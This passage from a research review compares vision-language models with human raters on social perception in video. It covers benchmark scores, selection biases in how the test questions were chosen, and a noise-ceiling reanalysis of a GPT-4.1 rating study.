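| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% | 52.3% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.2% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 44.0% |

The best model scores 31 points higher on visible cues than on inferred states. Making Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger adds 24 points on visible cues but only 12 on inferred states. Relationships are the hardest inferred state, partly because the question has 14 possible answers instead of the usual five.

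Many of the errors resemble the scene shortcuts found in action recognition. The models tend to answer "teacher and student" for people in a classroom, whatever they are doing. They answered "teammates" for two friends wearing the shirts of different sports teams. They also often mistook a boss and an employee for colleagues, a distinction that may depend on who defers to whom.

Some prediction questions don't require social perception. In one, officials escort a player off the field, and the correct answer is that he will probably go to the locker room next. Anyone who knows a little about sport could choose that answer without watching the video. Kong and colleagues suggest that models do better on prediction than on inferred states because they have learned such regularities from text.

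Kong and colleagues measured human accuracy only on the 200 questions that were hardest for models. People got 74.4% of these right, compared with 45.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 39.0% for GPT-5.1 and 37.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing questions because models fail them is bound to widen the gap, so the 29-point difference between people and Gemini 3 Pro can't be taken as the gap in social understanding in general. The full benchmark has a milder form of the same problem, because it excludes any machine-written question that three models all answered correctly. Some errors also weren't failures of perception, since GPT-5.1 often declined to draw conclusions about people from their appearance when human viewers readily did.

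*HUMANVBENCH* includes human scores for all 16 of its tasks. Its 2,475 questions are about videos of up to 30 seconds, and the table shows average scores for four groups of tasks.

| | Emotion | Identifying people | Behaviour | Matching speech to video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.4% | 25.2% | 22.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43.2% | 67.6% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.8% | 69.5% | 67.3% | – |
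| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 83.5% | 70.7% | 86.5% |
| People | 84.6% | 88.5% | 87.0% | 94.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro comes within five points of people at identifying someone from a description, or the reverse, but is 32 points behind on emotion. On several tasks, the wrong options come from mistakes models had made, which again favours people. But this can't explain the results on attitude, where the options are always positive, neutral, negative and indeterminate. People got 87.8% of the attitude questions right, compared with 53.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.8% for the best model.

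Failing to find the right person doesn't explain the gap on emotion either, because a red box usually marks the person in question. In crowds of more than eight, three strong models' accuracy at identifying people fell from 78.1% to 36.1%, while their accuracy on emotion stayed at about 50%. The drop is related to the confusion between neighbours in CrossHOI-Bench. More frames made little difference to accuracy on emotion. InternVL3.5 scored 45.2% with four frames and 47.2% with 16.

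### Studies that find close agreement

Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*. They collected human and model ratings of 138 social features in 468 film stills and 234 film clips. The features ranged from crying and lying down to personality traits and moral righteousness. The researchers analysed 136 of them, because the human raters didn't see the other two in any of the material. Ten people rated each feature in each still or clip. The main results came from GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4V, and the researchers averaged its ratings over five runs.

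The model's ratings correlated with the human average at 0.79 when all the features were pooled. The average correlation was 0.74 for both stills and clips when each feature was calculated separately. The second figure is the better guide, because a model can raise the pooled correlation just by giving high ratings to features that are common in films, such as talking, and low ratings to rare ones, such as nudity.

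Santavirta and colleagues compared how well the model's ratings and a single person's ratings matched the average of the other raters. The model did better on 85% of the features in clips and 95% in stills. But one person's ratings include a lot of individual variation that averaging removes, so this is an easy standard to beat.

They also compared two groups of five people, whose average ratings of the clips correlated at 0.81. Each group is a noisier standard than the ten-person average used for the model, so even this comparison is a little generous to the model. The Spearman–Brown formula can correct for the difference. If *r* is the correlation between two individual raters, the reliability of an average over *n* raters is:

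R(n) = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Setting R(5) to 0.81 gives an *r* of 0.46 and a reliability of about 0.90 for ten raters. The average of five new people's ratings should then correlate with the ten-person average at √(0.81 × 0.90), or 0.85, and a perfect model's ratings should correlate with it at √0.90, or 0.95. These are rough estimates because the published figures are averages over many features.

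| Source of the ratings of clips | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|
| One person | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1, five runs averaged | 0.74 |
| Five people, averaged | about 0.85 |
| A perfect model | about 0.95 |

The same result can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the standard used. GPT-4.1 predicts what people in general will say about a clip better than one person does, but it is well below the noise ceiling, the standard Garcia and colleagues apply.

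The material also differs. Garcia and colleagues used silent clips of everyday life, while Santavirta and colleagues used clips from films, which film-makers stage, light and edit so that an audience can follow what the characters feel. The film clips lasted about ten seconds, and GPT-4.1 received eight frames from each along with a transcript of the speech. Its training data may also have included well-known films, plot summaries and reviews.

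The model's weakest feature in the clips was "ignoring someone", at 0.27, compared with 0.93 for crying. Tears are visible in a single frame, but recognising that one person is ignoring another requires noticing that a response is missing. The model also did worse than a single person on hitting or hurting someone, where the blow may fall between two frames, and on yelling and whispering, where a transcript doesn't record volume.

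The claim about the "neural level" also differs from the one Garcia and colleagues tested. Santavirta and colleagues mapped which brain areas responded to social features in 97 people watching films, first using the human ratings and then the model's. The two overall maps correlated at 0.95, so researchers could often substitute the model's ratings for human ones in such a study. The study didn't compare the model's internal processing with the brain's.

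Models also come close to people on Social-IQ 2.0, an older set of questions about one-minute videos. Thumu, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIAL CAPTION*, report 82.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with transcripts, compared with about 85% for people without special training. But a small language model given only the transcript, the question and the four options scored 64.6%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. LongVA, a video model built on the same language model, scored 65.4% with both transcript and video, so the pictures added almost nothing. Gemini relies much less on the transcript and still scored 79.2% without it.

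How closely models match people depends on the kind of judgement, even when the models and material are the same. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026) compares ratings from Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaDA-V with those of people watching animated films. The models matched people more closely on how pleasant a scene was than on what it conveyed about the characters' mental states. They received only the pictures, and their ratings of mental states matched people's least on a film with a lot of dialogue, though their ratings of pleasantness still matched well there.
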